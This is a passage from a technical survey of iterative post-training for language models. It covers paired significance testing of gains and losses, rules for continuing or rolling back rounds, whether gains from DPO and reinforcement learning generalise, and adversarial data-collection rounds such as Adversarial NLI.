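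For the fifth test, a general-knowledge exam is not enough. *CapTrack* (2026) found that training after the initial stage did the most harm to robustness and default behaviour, which such exams miss. It also found that DPO caused less forgetting than supervised instruction training. Results should also appear separately for each subject, because *Beyond the Mean* (2026) found that, compared with the version it replaced, Llama 3.1 did worse in physics but better in economics, law and psychology. Both models must receive identically worded test prompts, because *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changes in wording moved results 11 to 58 times as much as reruns did.

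### Counting gains and losses separately

Suppose that on 1,000 new prompts, the trained model gets 60 right that the old model got wrong, and 40 wrong that the old model got right. The net gain is 20 prompts, or 2 points. The other 900 prompts have the same result for both models and say nothing about which is better. If training had no effect, each of the 100 changes would be equally likely to go either way, which gives

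$$z = \frac{60-40}{\sqrt{60+40}} = 2.0$$

A $z$ above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level, so this result is barely significant. The version of the test in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, and gives $19^2/100 = 3.61$, below the required 3.84. The exact test in *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, gives a p-value of 5.7%, which isn't significant either. Even if the true gain is exactly 2 points, a second test on 1,000 new prompts would reach 1.96 only about half the time.

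Comparing scores prompt by prompt is still much more sensitive than comparing two averages. If accuracy rose from 60% to 62% and the team treated the two scores as unrelated samples, $z$ would be only 0.9. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the paired comparison for this reason.

A net gain of 2 points can come from very different changes:

| Newly right | Newly wrong | Net gain | $z$ |
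|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 2 points | 4.5 |
| 60 | 40 | 2 points | 2.0 |
| 220 | 200 | 2 points | 1.0 |

The first model is clearly better. The third gives a different result on 420 prompts, and the 220 that now work don't help users who relied on the 200 that broke. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that remembering one fact does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore report both the losses and the gains, which can't be calculated from the two average scores.

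Some changes happen by chance. In the example with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.3, running the untrained model twice would produce about 150 changes in each direction. Guessing has a similar effect on multiple-choice tests. A model that knows 47% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options scores about 60%, and two runs on 1,000 questions would differ by about 100 in each direction. Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of these chance changes, but their formula would remove only about 53 in each direction. It treats a lucky guess in one run and a wrong answer in the next as independent, although both occur mostly on questions the model does not know.

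The paired test also assumes that the prompts are independent, and they aren't when many come from one template. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found that a model tends to pass or fail nearly all the cases of one type, so 40 such prompts may give little more information than one. In one of Schröder's third rounds, 93 programs became right and 39 became wrong, a $z$ of 4.7, but the range of plausible gains included zero when the analysis allowed for the exam's 25 templates. Miller found that grouping related questions in the analysis made the margin of error on a reading test up to three times as wide. A test of failure types therefore needs many types as well as many prompts.

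For planning the size of a test, Miller gives a formula for the number of independent questions. With a 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $d$, and $K$ answers per question from each model, it becomes

$$n \approx \frac{7.85}{d^2}\left(v + \frac{s_{\text{old}} + s_{\text{new}}}{K}\right)$$

Here $v$ is the variance across questions of the true difference between the models, and $s_{\text{old}}$ and $s_{\text{new}}$ are each model's average variance across answers to the same question. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions if the answers have no randomness. With the values from another of Miller's examples, it takes about 3,900 questions with one sampled answer each, or 1,300 with eight. By contrast, the automated training agent in *AutoTrainess* (2026) may choose between models using 32 answers or 5% of a benchmark, whichever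 is more. With 32 answers, a score near 50% has a standard error of 9 points.

### Testing after every round

At a 5% significance level, a test of a round that had no effect still shows a significant change one time in 20 on average. If ten rounds all have no effect and each is tested once, the chance that at least one shows a significant change is $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%. With five independent tests per round, it is 92%.

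A team that plans ten rounds can divide 5% by ten and require a probability below 0.5% in each, which means a $z$ of about 2.8. If it does not know how many rounds it will run, it can require a probability below $0.05/(t(t+1))$ in round $t$. The thresholds are 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on, and their total never exceeds 5%. Schröder recorded results against these three thresholds. The gain of 60 against 40 would fail the 2.5% threshold.

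When the test is small, a strict significance threshold can reject real improvements. Schröder's training loop accepted any model with a net gain on 400 questions, significant or not. One accepted model had gained 25 correct answers and lost 19, which could easily be chance, but on the separate exam it gained 99 and lost 55. A strict threshold would have rejected this model, but using a larger test is a better fix than loosening the threshold.

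A test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. In Schröder's later experiments, a separate program held the exam and returned only totals, so the training loop had no access to the questions. But the results still influenced how Schröder designed the next experiment, which is why the new exam was needed. A team should reserve one set of prompts for the end of a series of rounds.

### Did targeting cause the gain?

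A round can succeed for reasons that have nothing to do with targeting. The model has had more training, on more pairs, and perhaps with better answers. Separate training runs can isolate the cause:

| Compare the targeted round with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| The old model | The whole effect of the round |
| A run on the same number of pairs from random prompts | The choice of prompts |
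| One run on the same amount of data, all collected with the starting model | Collecting new data each round |

The random run must start from the same weights and use the same judge, training steps, penalty and source of chosen answers. APT's comparison, described earlier, also removed the retrieved prompts, so it did not isolate the choice of failures. In Schröder's comparison, which is the one in the last row, three rounds reached 16.7% and a single run on the same amount of data from the starting model reached 14.6%. The analysis could not rule out chance as the cause of this 2.1-point difference.

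The way a team builds pairs can weaken the comparison with random prompts. If each pair needs a right and a wrong answer from the model itself, random prompts that the model always gets right drop out, so the random run is partly targeted too. Suppose the team draws eight answers to each of the 1,000 prompts from the earlier example. The half with a pass rate of 0.3 supply 62% of the pairs. If the team first draws one answer to each prompt and continues only with the prompts the model failed, those with a pass rate of 0.3 supply 92%. The experiment then compares 62% with 92%, a much smaller contrast than "random" and "targeted" suggest.

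Two sets with the same number of pairs can take different amounts of computation to build. In this example, 1,000 pairs take about 10,600 sampled answers with random prompts and 11,700 with targeting. The difference would be much larger if failures were rare. The team should run the comparison once with equal numbers of pairs, to see whether pairs built from failures improve the model more, and once with equal total computation, to see whether finding failures is worth the extra sampling.

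One training run per method is not enough. Schröder retrained four models on the same data with different random seeds, giving four pairs that differed only by chance. On the questions that only one model of each pair got right, one pair split 87 to 57 and another 35 to 55. With $z$ values of 2.5 and 2.1, these two pairs would count as significantly different. Scores can also vary when a system is rerun without retraining. In *AOI* (2026), five runs of one system for diagnosing cloud failures scored between 31.4% and 41.9%. The paired test can show that one model beats another, but showing that one method beats another requires repeated training, with at least three runs per method. A team that compares several methods also has to correct for the number of comparisons. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) found that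 claims about rankings held up only after both this correction and pairing by question.

### A second judge, length and variety

If the training judge also scores the test, the model may score well because it has learned that judge's biases. A second judge that had no part in selecting prompts, labelling pairs or choosing between models helps to detect this. If the new model's win rate rises by 8 points with the training judge but only 1 point with the second, most of the gain is probably over-optimisation. The second judge should come from a different model family, and people should read a sample of the disagreements, since both judges can share a bias towards confident or elaborate answers.

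The team should report the length-controlled win rate next to the ordinary one, since most of eva's gain on AlpacaEval disappeared after the length correction. It can also compute the win rate only on prompts where the two models' answers differ in length by less than 10%.

Pass@k shows whether a model has become more reliable on some problems but lost the ability to solve others. If two problems have pass rates of 0.5 and 0.02 before training, and 0.9 and 0 afterwards, average pass@1 rises from 26% to 45%, but pass@64 falls from 86% to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem. That problem then can't supply preference pairs from the model's own answers, since none of them are correct. The improvement-set test, which checks whether the old model could already solve the newly solved problems, also uses pass@k.

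A fall in the variety of a model's answers can give an earlier warning. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) drew 50 answers per problem after each round and measured variety in three ways, separately for right and wrong answers: the share of distinct word sequences, the difference in meaning according to an embedding model, and, in mathematics, the share of distinct equations. All three fell over the rounds under supervised training, DPO and a mixture of the two. The fall among right answers is the concern, because a model loses nothing useful when its mistakes become less varied.

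### When to continue, roll back or stop

The following rules are based on judgement, and no published experiment has tested them together. The team should choose the margins before training, when it does not yet know which choice would favour the new model.

1. Continue if the new model beats the old one on new prompts of the failure types at that round's threshold, the second judge agrees, and the plausible loss on earlier successes and unrelated tasks stays within the margin, for example 1 point. The whole range of plausible values has to stay within it, because a small test can miss a large loss.
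2. If the result is unclear, test more prompts before training again. Another round would add a second uncertain change to the first.
3. Roll back to the saved weights if earlier successes or unrelated tasks fall by more than the margin, after allowing for the old model's own reruns, or if the training judge's score rises while the second judge's falls.
4. If the old failures improve but new prompts of the same types do not, roll back and rebuild the round with more varied prompts.
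5. If length-controlled results stay flat while the ordinary win rate rises, keep the old model and select pairs with more similar lengths.
6. If several runs on random prompts match the targeted runs at equal cost, stop targeting. More rounds may still help, but the search for failures is not earning its keep.
7. If pass@64 or the variety of right answers falls in two successive rounds, stop training on the model's own answers alone. Add verified solutions from elsewhere, or restart from an earlier model.
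8. Stop altogether when two rounds in a row have a plausible gain smaller than the least that would justify their cost. Wu and colleagues saw accuracy level off or dip after four or five rounds. Before stopping, check a sample of the remaining failures by hand, because judge errors can make up most of the failure set by then.

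## Whether the gains hold on different problems

After release, a model receives prompts that its developers never collected, from people who may not share the training judge's preferences. A gain can hold under one of these changes and disappear under another, and researchers have tested some changes far more than others.

### Four kinds of shift

Suppose a team trains a model on short programs that process lists, with an automatic checker as the judge.

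| Shift | Example | What the training may not have taught |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts of the same type | Sum the even numbers in odd positions | A method that works beyond the training prompts |
| Harder problems | Write a program that combines ten such steps | Skills that only long problems need |
| Another domain | Explain a clause in a contract | Anything outside programming |
| Another judge or user population | Satisfy a reviewer who wants readable code | Qualities that the checker ignores |

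Prompts from people trying to make the model fail can combine several of these shifts, and testing with live users changes both the prompts and the judge.

### Three iterative methods on four tasks

*Progress or Regress?* (2024) was an early attempt to examine more than the headline score. Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on a task's training problems. In every later round, the current model wrote 50 answers to each of the same problems, and the researchers used an answer key to mark them right or wrong. Iterative supervised fine-tuning trained on the right answers, iterative DPO paired right answers with wrong ones, and a third method alternated between the two.

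They ran all three methods on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The four tasks were CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday situations), GSM8K, MATH and MBPP (short Python programs). The results for Mistral-7B are typical:

| Task | After the first fine-tuning | Iterative supervised | Iterative DPO | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 73.4% | 77.8% | 79.9% | 79.6% |
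| GSM8K | 61.8% | 68.9% | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| MATH | 11.6% | 15.4% | 15.3% | 17.6% |
| MBPP | 35.2% | 35.8% | 37.0% | 36.4% |

The gains were measured on new prompts of the same type. Every method improved every model on every task, but each figure comes from the round that scored best on the test set, so the smallest gains may be luck. For example, the supervised method's gain on MBPP is three problems out of 500.

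Accuracy levelled off or dipped after four or five rounds. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports that continued reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems made a model worse at the same task.

The best method depended on how often the model was already right. When more than half of its sampled answers were correct, one of the two methods that used DPO won in all eight cases. When fewer were correct, the purely supervised method won in three of four cases. This makes sense because a weak model produces few correct answers to use in DPO pairs.

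### The improvement-set test

A higher score may mean that the model has learned to solve new problems or that it more reliably solves problems it could already solve some of the time. To distinguish between these possibilities, Wu and colleagues collected an "improvement set" of test problems that the first fine-tuned model got wrong and a later model got right, both using greedy decoding. They then let the first model try each problem up to 64 times.

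With Mistral-7B, the first model solved nearly all of the problems. One problem was to find how many grams of chips a person can eat without exceeding a daily calorie limit. An early model's greedy answer was 1,050 grams, although the bag holds only 300. The right answer, 48 grams, was already among the early samples, and a later model gave it under greedy decoding. Wu and colleagues conclude that the rounds mainly taught the model to select correct answers it could already produce.

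That is still useful to someone who asks a question once. A model with a 5% pass rate on a problem has a 96% chance of solving it within 64 attempts, so a model can score nearly perfectly on this test and still fail most of the time. If training gets the model to solve such a problem on the first attempt, it has fixed a real failure.

The test is also much weaker on some tasks than on others. CommonsenseQA offers five options per question, and random guessing would find the right one within 16 attempts 97% of the time. Solving a programming problem by luck is far less likely. The comparison also starts after the first fine-tuning, so it cannot detect abilities the model gained during that fine-tuning.

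### From school problems to competition algebra

To test harder problems, Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on GSM8K and evaluated it on the algebra problems in MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. Iterative DPO raised overall accuracy. The supervised and alternating methods lowered it, even though both had improved accuracy on GSM8K.

However, the gap between easy and hard problems widened under all three methods. The measure was

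$$\text{disparity} = \frac{a_1 - a_5}{a_1}$$

where $a_1$ is the accuracy on the easiest level and $a_5$ the accuracy on the hardest. Wu and colleagues infer that DPO improved easy problems at the expense of hard ones. The disparity alone does not establish this. If accuracy rises from 40% to 60% on the easiest level and from 10% to 12% on the hardest, the disparity grows from 0.75 to 0.80 although the model has improved on both. To find out whether hard problems suffered, one has to look at $a_5$ by itself.

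Five rounds of the alternating method on GSM8K improved Llama-2-70B's accuracy on MATH, whereas the same method had hurt the smaller Mistral-7B. The researchers suspect that larger models generalise better, but this was a single experiment. The training also updated only a small set of added weights, which may have protected the model's existing abilities.

The paper gives mixed evidence on whether gains from rounds hold on different problems. All three methods worked on new problems of the same type. On harder problems, DPO helped the smaller model overall, and the alternating method helped the larger one. The two methods with supervised steps failed most clearly, on a 7-billion-parameter model. None of the methods targeted the model's failures.

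### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

A larger dispute on the same point began in 2025 over reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker scores the answers. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their starting models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew.

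In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems with GRPO. They tested it on 821 new problems from the same collection and on MATH-500:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 34.5 | 67.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
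| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 74.4 | 66.3 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 75.4 | 65.3 | 66.6 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 76.3 | 64.3 | 63.9 | 95.4 |

The first 150 steps raised pass@1 on new problems almost as much as on the training problems. After that, pass@1 rose by another 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on new ones and 1.9 on MATH-500. With 128 prompts per step, the model had gone through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times by the end. Much of the late gain probably came from this repetition, and gains from fresh prompts might have transferred better.

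Pass@256 on the new problems fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. Most of that loss also came after step 150, so stopping early would have kept nearly all of the original range of solvable problems. MATH-500 was easier for this model than the training problems, so the experiment does not test harder problems. Some of the initial jump may also come from learning the answer format, because untrained base models often give answers in the wrong form.

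A model can guess the right number despite faulty reasoning, which complicates such tests. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the starting model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. Guessing alone therefore does not explain the wide range of GSM8K problems the starting model can solve.

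### The reply from prolonged training

In *ProRL*, also from 2025, Liu, Diao and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve if the training runs long enough. Their recipe periodically resets the reference model and uses dynamic sampling. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested the resulting models in *The Invisible Leash?*. They gave the starting and trained models the same number of attempts, often thousands per problem, and recorded which problems each solved at least once.

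ProRL's second version, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 48 problems that its starting model had failed, and failed 175 that the starting model had solved. The paired test described earlier gives a $z$ of 8.5, so chance is a poor explanation, although similar puzzles are not fully independent. The imbalance is much smaller in percentage terms. The trained model solved 5.7% of the 841 problems that the starting model had failed, and failed 6.8% of the 2,563 that the starting model had solved. Most of the newly solved problems were outside mathematics.

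The same models improved greatly when allowed only one attempt per question. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL's first version answered 96% of questions correctly on one attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, although both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and its starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and its starting model 40%.

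Results from very large numbers of attempts can be misleading on tests with a limited range of answers. AIME, a mathematics competition, accepts only whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would find almost every answer within 8,192 attempts. This favors models whose wrong answers vary more. With that many attempts, the starting model scored 93.3% on AIME 2024 and ProRL scored 83.3%, but this gap is weaker evidence that ProRL lost ability than losses on problems whose answers are hard to guess.

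Small experiments add little evidence. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its result decisive because pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, but on a 30-problem test that fall would be a single problem.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, suggest that both sides describe a different stage of training. They calculate the average change in the logit of a choice $v$, which is the model's score for that choice before it converts scores into probabilities:

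$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_v] = \eta\,\pi(v)\Big[(1-\pi(v))\,\hat A(v) - \sum_{u \neq v} \pi(u)\,\hat A(u)\Big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\pi(v)$ is the probability of choice $v$, and $\hat A(v)$ is its advantage, meaning how far its reward exceeds the average. The factor $\pi(v)$ makes the change small for choices the model rarely makes.

Suppose a model can begin a solution in three ways. A common opening leads to a right answer 60% of the time, a bad one 10% and a rare one 90%:

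| | Common opening | Bad opening | Rare opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early share of attempts | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| Early change in logit, divided by $\eta$ | +0.121 | −0.126 | +0.005 |
| Late share of attempts | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Late change in logit, divided by $\eta$ | +0.002 | −0.005 | +0.003 |

Early in training, the common opening receives 22 times as large a push as the better but rare one. Once the bad opening has almost disappeared, the common opening is only average, and the rare one gets the larger push. Longer training can then help the model find the better method, provided the rare opening hasn't disappeared by then. Its probability can shrink as the common opening's grows.

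Yao and colleagues propose learning only from the below-average answers. Lowering the probability of these answers redistributes it among all the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities, which preserves more variety than raising the probability of the successful answers. In their experiments, this method gave competitive accuracy and largely kept the starting model's diversity. The explanation makes the two sets of results compatible, but a team cannot use it to predict how long training must continue before the second stage begins.

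### Generalisation and variety

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a model can lose variety and still generalise well. The study compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from a reward model, on summarisation and instruction following. Reinforcement learning generalised better to new inputs, and its advantage grew as those inputs became less like the training data. It also produced much less varied answers. The summarisation test went from online posts to news articles, so it covers another domain, but the study did not train models in rounds.

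In *Progress or Regress?*, variety also fell under iterative DPO while accuracy on MATH algebra rose. Wu and colleagues suggest that falling variety may limit generalisation, yet in both studies the method that generalised best also lost variety. However, DPO kept slightly more variety in meaning than the supervised method, so the amount lost may matter.

Later work shows that variety in wording is an incomplete guide to the range of answers a model can reach. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its answers were as unpredictable, word by word, as the starting model's. The trained model still solved fewer problems than the starting model when both had many attempts. *The Invisible Leash?* found that some models became less certain about their next word while their final answers became more concentrated. A team that counts distinct phrases could therefore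 miss that the answers have become less varied.

The source of the training answers matters too. Wu, Xuan and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by supervised fine-tuning on a dataset that included a teacher model's solutions. They trained another on the same problems with DAPO, which learned from the model's own attempts. On Minerva, a set of scientific and mathematical problems, the DAPO model solved 40.8% with one attempt per problem, compared with 36.0% for the supervised model. With 256 attempts, the supervised model solved 66.9% and the DAPO model 55.2%.

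This need not conflict with the poor results of supervised training in *Progress or Regress?*, where the model imitated its own answers. Solutions from outside the model can introduce methods that it would rarely find itself. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems than its starting model at every number of attempts they tested.

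### When the judge or the users change

The judge has to generalise as well. Lin and colleagues compared the reward implied by DPO with a separately trained reward model in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). They measured how often each scored the chosen answer above the rejected one. Both fitted the training data about equally well, but in five settings that differed from the training data, DPO's implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst.

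A small drop in a judge's accuracy causes a proportionally larger drop in the margin of right labels over wrong ones. A judge that labels 700 of 1,000 pairs correctly produces 400 more right labels than wrong ones. If it labels 670 correctly, the margin is 340, which is 15% smaller. The result supports keeping a separate reward model in iterative DPO instead of using the policy's implicit reward to label the policy's new answers. The study used fixed preference data, so it did not measure how the difference between the two changes over rounds.

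Wolf and colleagues followed a judge over four rounds, but the simulated human behind the labels stayed the same and the test instructions were of the same type. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether the results hold for people with other preferences.

*From Approximation to Emergence* warns that high accuracy on held-out preferences can hide consistent failure for a minority of raters. Suppose 90% of the comparisons come from one group, whose preferences the reward model predicts correctly 80% of the time, and 10% come from another, whose preferences it predicts correctly 40% of the time. Overall accuracy is 76%, but the model does worse than a coin toss for the smaller group. More rounds with the same mix of raters might not correct this, because most of the new labels would also come from the majority.

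A team can at least report results separately for each group and ask raters who took no part in training to judge the final model. None of the experiments in this section tests whether gains over several rounds hold for a new population of users.

### Targeted training on new and harder problems

Yue and colleagues also trained models on the same 2,000 problems with DAPO, which uses dynamic sampling, and with methods that do not filter prompts. The table gives pass@1:

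| Method | Training problems | New problems of the same type | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 26.1 | 25.1 | 74.4 |
| RLOO | 28.6 | 28.1 | 75.0 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.2 | 28.0 | 75.4 |
| DAPO | 31.4 | 26.5 | 75.6 |

DAPO was clearly ahead on the training problems, but RLOO and Reinforce++, two other reinforcement-learning methods, did better on new ones. DAPO also needed three to six times as many samples per batch. Filtering a small pool of problems makes the model train on the remaining ones more often, which may explain why so little of DAPO's lead carried over. DAPO changes other parts of the algorithm too, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of targeting, but it is still a reason to add new prompts to a targeted round.

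Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran three separate targeted rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. The current model tries every training problem 256 times, with three different random seeds. The average position of its first correct answer sets the problem's difficulty.
2. A teacher writes solutions to 20 problems. Ten are just beyond the reach of 32 attempts, and the other ten are the nearest among those that 256 attempts did not solve. The model imitates these solutions.
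3. The model trains with GRPO on a range of difficulties that extends to the unsolved problems but keeps enough solvable ones to provide a signal. The next round measures every problem again.

They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two years of AIME and on MATH-500. The averages below are calculated from the results for each model:

| Test | Start | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Targeted rounds |
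|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| MATH-500, pass@1 | 22.4 | 32.5 | 41.4 |
| AIME 2024, pass@256 | 36.0 | 32.7 | 48.4 |
| AIME 2025, pass@256 | 24.4 | 28.0 | 35.8 |
| MATH-500, pass@256 | 86.6 | 84.8 | 92.1 |

Across the five models, 226 of the 538 cases that a starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable, while only 38 cases went from solvable to unsolvable. Sampling luck should produce about as many gains as losses, so it cannot explain this difference. ProRL reports the reverse pattern.

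The advantage over ordinary training may be overstated. In this experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B to only 24.0% on MATH-500, while the targeted rounds raised it to 63.9%. Yue and colleagues raised the same model to 74.4% with 150 steps of ordinary GRPO. The data and test settings differed, but the comparison suggests the ordinary run was a weak baseline. Some starting scores also look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, began at 0% on AIME 2024 and 15.2% on MATH-500, possibly because of limits on answer length or problems with the format.

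The targeted rounds did not give the best score on every benchmark. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher on MATH-500 (46.2% against 34.4%) and on AIME 2025. Each year of AIME has only 30 problems, so a difference of 3.3 points can come from a single problem.

Cai and colleagues compared only the starting model, the ordinary run and the full method, so the teacher's solutions may have produced most of the improvement regardless of which problems they addressed. One could test whether the targeting matters by giving the model teacher solutions to 20 random problems in each round and keeping everything else the same.

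*SCALER* (2026) continuously adjusts the tasks it generates to keep them near the limit of the model's current ability, and trains the model on them with reinforcement learning. With comparable training budgets, it had the highest average among the methods in its main comparison. It also improved on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects, and BBEH, a set of varied reasoning tasks. This is evidence that targeted training can help in other domains, though the variety of the tasks may matter as much as their difficulty.

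The main experiments differ both in how they chose prompts and in the shifts they tested:

| Experiment | Choice of training prompts | Shifts tested |
|---|---|---|
| *Progress or Regress?* | Same pool in every round | Same type, harder |
| Wolf and colleagues | Same type of instructions in every round | Same type, with new answers for the judge |
| Kirk and colleagues | Fixed data, no rounds | Same type, another domain |
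| Lin and colleagues | Fixed data, no rounds | New data for the judge |
| Yue and colleagues | Fixed pool, filtered in the DAPO run | Same type, another source |
| ProRL models in *The Invisible Leash?* | Dynamic sampling | Mathematics and several other domains |
| Cai and colleagues | Targeted rounds | Same type, with some harder problems |
| *SCALER* | New tasks near the model's limit | Same type, another domain |

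Only one of these eight experiments ran separate targeted rounds, and it used reinforcement learning with teacher solutions. Two used preference comparisons in rounds, but each drew on a fixed pool of prompts or the same type of instructions throughout.

The earlier results for APT, eva and Arena Learning include tests in other domains, and they suggest that targeted rounds need not damage other abilities. They do not show that targeting produces gains that transfer. Showing this would require the comparison with random prompts described earlier, with both runs scored on harder problems and in a domain that neither had trained on.

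## Rounds built from adversarial prompts

Researchers in language understanding have compared training on data aimed at a model's failures with training on ordinary data, using tests outside the training domain. In each round, people write prompts intended to make the current model fail, and the researchers retrain the model on these adversarial prompts. The writers then start again with the new model. The findings apply only partly to assistants trained on preference pairs, because the models studied were classifiers and reading systems that learned from correct labels.

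### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a passage and a hypothesis and decides whether the passage implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid people to write hypotheses that a model would misjudge. A round worked as follows:

1. A writer received a passage and one of the three labels, and wrote a hypothesis to fit the label.
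2. If the model predicted the right label, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.
3. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement.
4. The researchers trained a new model on ordinary data and all the rounds so far, including attempts that had not fooled the old model.

The share of hypotheses that were confirmed errors fell from 18% in the first round to 8% in the second, partly because the first round used BERT and the second used RoBERTa, a stronger model.

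The test sets contain only confirmed errors, so RoBERTa's scores on the later ones are low by design. BERT was not the opponent after the first round, which makes it a fairer guide to whether one round helps with the next round's failures:

| BERT's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | SNLI, an ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 91.3% |
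| Plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% | 91.3% |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% | 90.9% |
| Plus all three | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% | 90.9% |

Training on data from the first two rounds raised accuracy on the third round's test by less than 5 points, to the 33% expected from guessing. Adding the third round's own data raised it another 13 points. The third round was the largest and introduced new sources such as news and fiction, which explains some of this difference, but fixing the failures from earlier rounds still did little to fix those in the third.

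Accuracy on SNLI hardly changed, because the training data still included the ordinary examples. RoBERTa scored 92.6% on SNLI with all the data and 83.5% with only the adversarial data, though that set was also much smaller.

### One round on 10,000 passages

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tested whether adversarial questions are better training data than ordinary ones. Workers wrote questions about 10,000 Wikipedia passages. Some, chosen at random, saw a model's answers and earned a bonus for each question it got wrong, while the others wrote without a model. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group.

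The table gives results for RoBERTa after training on about 11,300 questions. BERT was the model the workers tried to fool. Scores are the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one, averaged here over the tests in each column.

| Training questions | Three adversarial tests | Twelve other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| Adversarial, whether or not they fooled BERT | 33.5 | 42.6 |
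| Adversarial, only those that fooled BERT | 32.8 | 38.0 |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on other adversarial tests but lowered them on the broader collection. Most of the harm came from keeping only the questions that fooled the model. Without that filter, the loss was 1.3 points, or 2.6 excluding DROP, a test in the broader collection that was also written adversarially. When the researchers added 23,100 ordinary questions to the training data, the model trained on unfiltered adversarial questions still scored 8 points higher on the adversarial tests and only 0.7 points lower on the others.

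BERT itself did worse, averaging 3 points lower on the twelve tests with unfiltered adversarial questions than with ordinary ones, and 10 points lower with only the successful adversarial ones.

The bonus changed what people asked. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 103 of the adversarial ones and 50 of those that had fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good at dates, so the workers moved on to other subjects.

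Nie and colleagues found that confirmed errors were more useful than other attempts, but their development sets also consist of confirmed errors. Their result therefore does not contradict the losses on ordinary tests.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that one round was too few. They collected natural language inference (NLI) data over 20 rounds, using ten passages and three separate groups of writers. One group worked without a model, one faced the same model throughout, and one faced a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round.

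For the test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 hypotheses about the same ten passages without trying to fool a model. Ordinary data gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, the data written against the updated model gave 84.4% accuracy, with 26% fewer errors than ordinary data, which implies about 79% accuracy for ordinary data. People scored 93.2%.

Data collected against the fixed opponent was also better than data collected without an opponent. When Wallace and colleagues trained a different model, ALBERT, on the three datasets, it scored 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with data collected against the fixed opponent and 85.8% with data collected against the updated one. Using a fixed opponent thus accounted for 1.5 of the 2.7 points gained. Updating the opponent added the other 1.2 points, or about 12 test questions, although for RoBERTa the difference between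 the two opponents was statistically significant.

Adversarial examples cost about twice as much as ordinary ones, so the same budget would have paid for roughly 40 rounds of ordinary examples. Those extra rounds might not have closed the gap, since accuracy with ordinary data had already levelled off.

### Why the two studies differ

| | Kaushik and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
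| Rounds | 1 | 20 |
| Passages offered to writers | 10,000 | 10 |
| Training examples per passage used | About 3 | About 700 |
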